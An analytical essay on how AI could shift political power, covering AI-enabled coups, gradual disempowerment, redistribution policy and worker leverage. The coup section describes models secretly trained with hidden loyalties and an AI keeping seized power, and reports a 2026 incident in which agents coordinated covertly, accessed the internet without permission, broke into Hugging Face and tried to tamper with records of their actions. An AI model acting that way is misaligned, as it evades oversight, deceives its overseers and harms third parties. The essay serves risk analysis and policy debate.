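Some direct evidence for the theory comes from Britain. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots, in which farm workers smashed threshing machines. In the 1831 election, English constituencies near the riots elected more supporters of electoral reform, and Parliament extended the vote the following year. But fear of revolution can't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when hardly anyone expected them to revolt.

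If the theory is right, workers had leverage because elites could lose more by refusing them than by sharing with them. Workers could stop production and riot in large numbers, and elites needed ordinary men to put the riots down. Military technology has affected this balance before. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons let a small warrior elite dominate the battlefield, until cheaper iron made it possible to arm whole armies and power became less concentrated. Drones could concentrate power or spread it, depending on how many people can get them.

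AI that could replace both workers and soldiers would move a society towards the first row of the table. People who already have the vote would be in a stronger position than people who still had to win it, because elites would have to take the vote away from them.

### How a small group could seize power

Taking away people's political rights normally requires help from many other people. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because some troops refused to attack the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this safeguard by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup requires.

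A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AI systems that obey even his illegal orders. An insider at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to her, and those models might pass on that loyalty to the successors they help build. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computer networks.

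Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. They also propose that auditors check these systems for hidden loyalties and that several independent institutions have access to the most capable ones. These measures would be much easier to introduce before anyone had a decisive advantage.

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, and present systems couldn't replace an army. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would also have to trust the AI, since they couldn't easily use people to control it while it seized power for them. If its real aims differed from theirs, it could keep the power for itself.

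An incident in July 2026 makes this risk more believable. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI had roughly 1,200 AI agents work on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. This was far from a coup, and anyone planning one would need thousands of AI systems to follow orders much more reliably than these agents did.

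### How people could lose power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. They say people influence the economy and the state deliberately, as when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike, and also as a side effect of being needed. A government that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers can't treat their families too badly.

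Replacing people with AI would weaken their influence over the state, which would get its taxes from AI companies, police its citizens with machines that obeyed every order, and rely on AI to draft and interpret its laws. This could happen even if no official wanted it, because companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose customers to faster rivals, and countries that did so might fall behind militarily.

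Efforts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income. People would have money to spend, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens, instead of the other way round.

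People could lose power in relative or absolute terms. In a relative loss, they would stay well off but have less and less influence over an economy that mainly serves AI operations. In an absolute loss, they would struggle to get necessities because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy. The economy could look healthy for years during a relative loss, so rising incomes wouldn't prove that people still had power.

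Elites might not be safe either. In the intelligence curse, powerful people at first use AI so that they no longer need everyone else, while in gradual disempowerment they also hand over their own decisions to AI. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* similarly objects that AI able to run the entire economy would already be dangerously capable and might be impossible to control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. He argues that major technological changes have repeatedly led to organised resistance, that displaced professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers were, and that countries with different institutions will adopt AI differently. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed, because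 it works best while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

### Votes, taxes, ownership and rivals

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Someone will receive the money from automation, so voters could choose governments that redistribute it, especially to people who have lost their jobs. The example of pensioners, who have an income without working, supports this. But Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, so people would keep their votes but might not be able to change much with them.

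The position paper on token taxes argues that governments should tax the use of AI, and should start before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The right taxes will change as automation advances. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies for economies where AI is only a tool, where it does some of the essential work, and where it does all of that work. A tax on wages could pay for retraining in the first, but would raise almost nothing in the last. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

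Broad ownership could make people less dependent on the government. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democracy could become unstable if workers owned little of the capital that earned most of the income, and gives Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a counterexample. Norway's rule is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, so even a fund this large couldn't replace most people's wages. A government would find it harder to take away shares that people owned themselves than to withhold payments from a public fund, but courts would still have to protect those shares.

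Elites also compete with each other. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power work only while no company, state or branch of government can vastly out-think the others. Spreading advanced AI across many organisations could help preserve them. Rival politicians might also bid for public support, as long as voters could put them in office. But if power came mainly from chips and energy, rivals would have more to gain by courting the owners of those resources than by courting voters.

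We can't yet say how likely these defences are to fail. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI could create great abundance and freedom, and treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very serious risk.

### How much time people would have

Suppose machines take over 5% of today's work each year, and people need three years of strikes and elections to win a law that gives everyone shares in AI companies. People would still be doing 85% of the work when the law passed, so elites would have strong reasons to respect it. If machines took over all the work within two years, people would have no labour left to withhold by the end of the campaign.

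People can also own more if they have longer to save. A worker who invested $5,000 a year at a 5% return would have about $165,000 after twenty years, enough for an income of around $8,300 a year. After two years, she would have about $10,000, enough for around $500 a year.

However, slow displacement can make people wait too long. Workers have the most leverage at the beginning, when few have lost their jobs and the need to act is least obvious. Elites would have time to protect their own posts, though they might keep little more than the titles.

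An intelligence explosion could concentrate power before most people had lost their jobs. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI speeds up its research tenfold, the company can make what would be five years of progress at today's pace before the rival reaches the same starting point. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could similarly turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They want governments to prepare policies in advance, because normal lawmaking couldn't keep up.

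Most elites would lose influence too. Legislators, generals and the owners of other companies might keep their titles, but only the few people who controlled the best AI systems would have much say in what happened next. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many decisions in such a period to be hard to reverse, so even brief control could have lasting effects. If the AI systems escaped control, those few people would lose their power as well.

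An intelligence explosion in software wouldn't immediately make everyone except the AI's owners powerless. The owners would still need people to run power stations, maintain data centres and grow food until they had enough robots. In 1920, a general strike helped to defeat the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup in Germany, within a few days. A strike could also work against people who used AI to seize power, unless they had enough machines under their control to force the strikers back to work or replace them.

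People might also act before an explosion. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to surpass people. Fear of losing their leverage could lead workers to strike, or governments to seize AI companies, while AI was still fairly weak.

### Having an income and having a role

A person can lose her job and still have a good income, or keep her job and income but have no influence over how her country uses AI. The table shows how people could have some of these without the others.

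| Outcome | Most people's income | Most people's role | Elites' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow displacement, and democracy holds | Benefits, dividends and some wages | Voters and owners, with fewer paid workers | Keep their posts and answer to voters |
| Gradual disempowerment | Could stay high for years | Elections change little | Keep their titles while AI makes more decisions |
| A small group seizes power | Depends on what the group chooses to give | No say in government | Only the group has real power |
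| AI escapes human control | Nobody can guarantee it | None that people can secure | None that elites can secure |

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tried to measure how much people value their jobs apart from the pay. The survey, supported by Google DeepMind, covered 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. That fifth included similar shares of low, middle and high earners.

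The answers also depended on what people wanted from work. To leave their jobs, workers who valued the work itself typically asked for 80% of their salary, those who worked mainly for the money asked for 70%, and those who cared most about status asked for 60%. Of those motivated by status, 55% planned to keep doing formal work, such as starting a business or finding another job, while 79% of those motivated by money would choose leisure or travel.

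Respondents were answering a question about leaving voluntarily, in a world where other jobs still existed. The status-seekers' plans would fail if machines did nearly all paid work, so the survey probably understates what a guaranteed income would have to make up for. Many of the others said they would volunteer or care for people, which could give them a purpose and a community. This work would give them much less leverage than a job the economy depended on, because a government that got its revenue from machines would lose little if they stopped.
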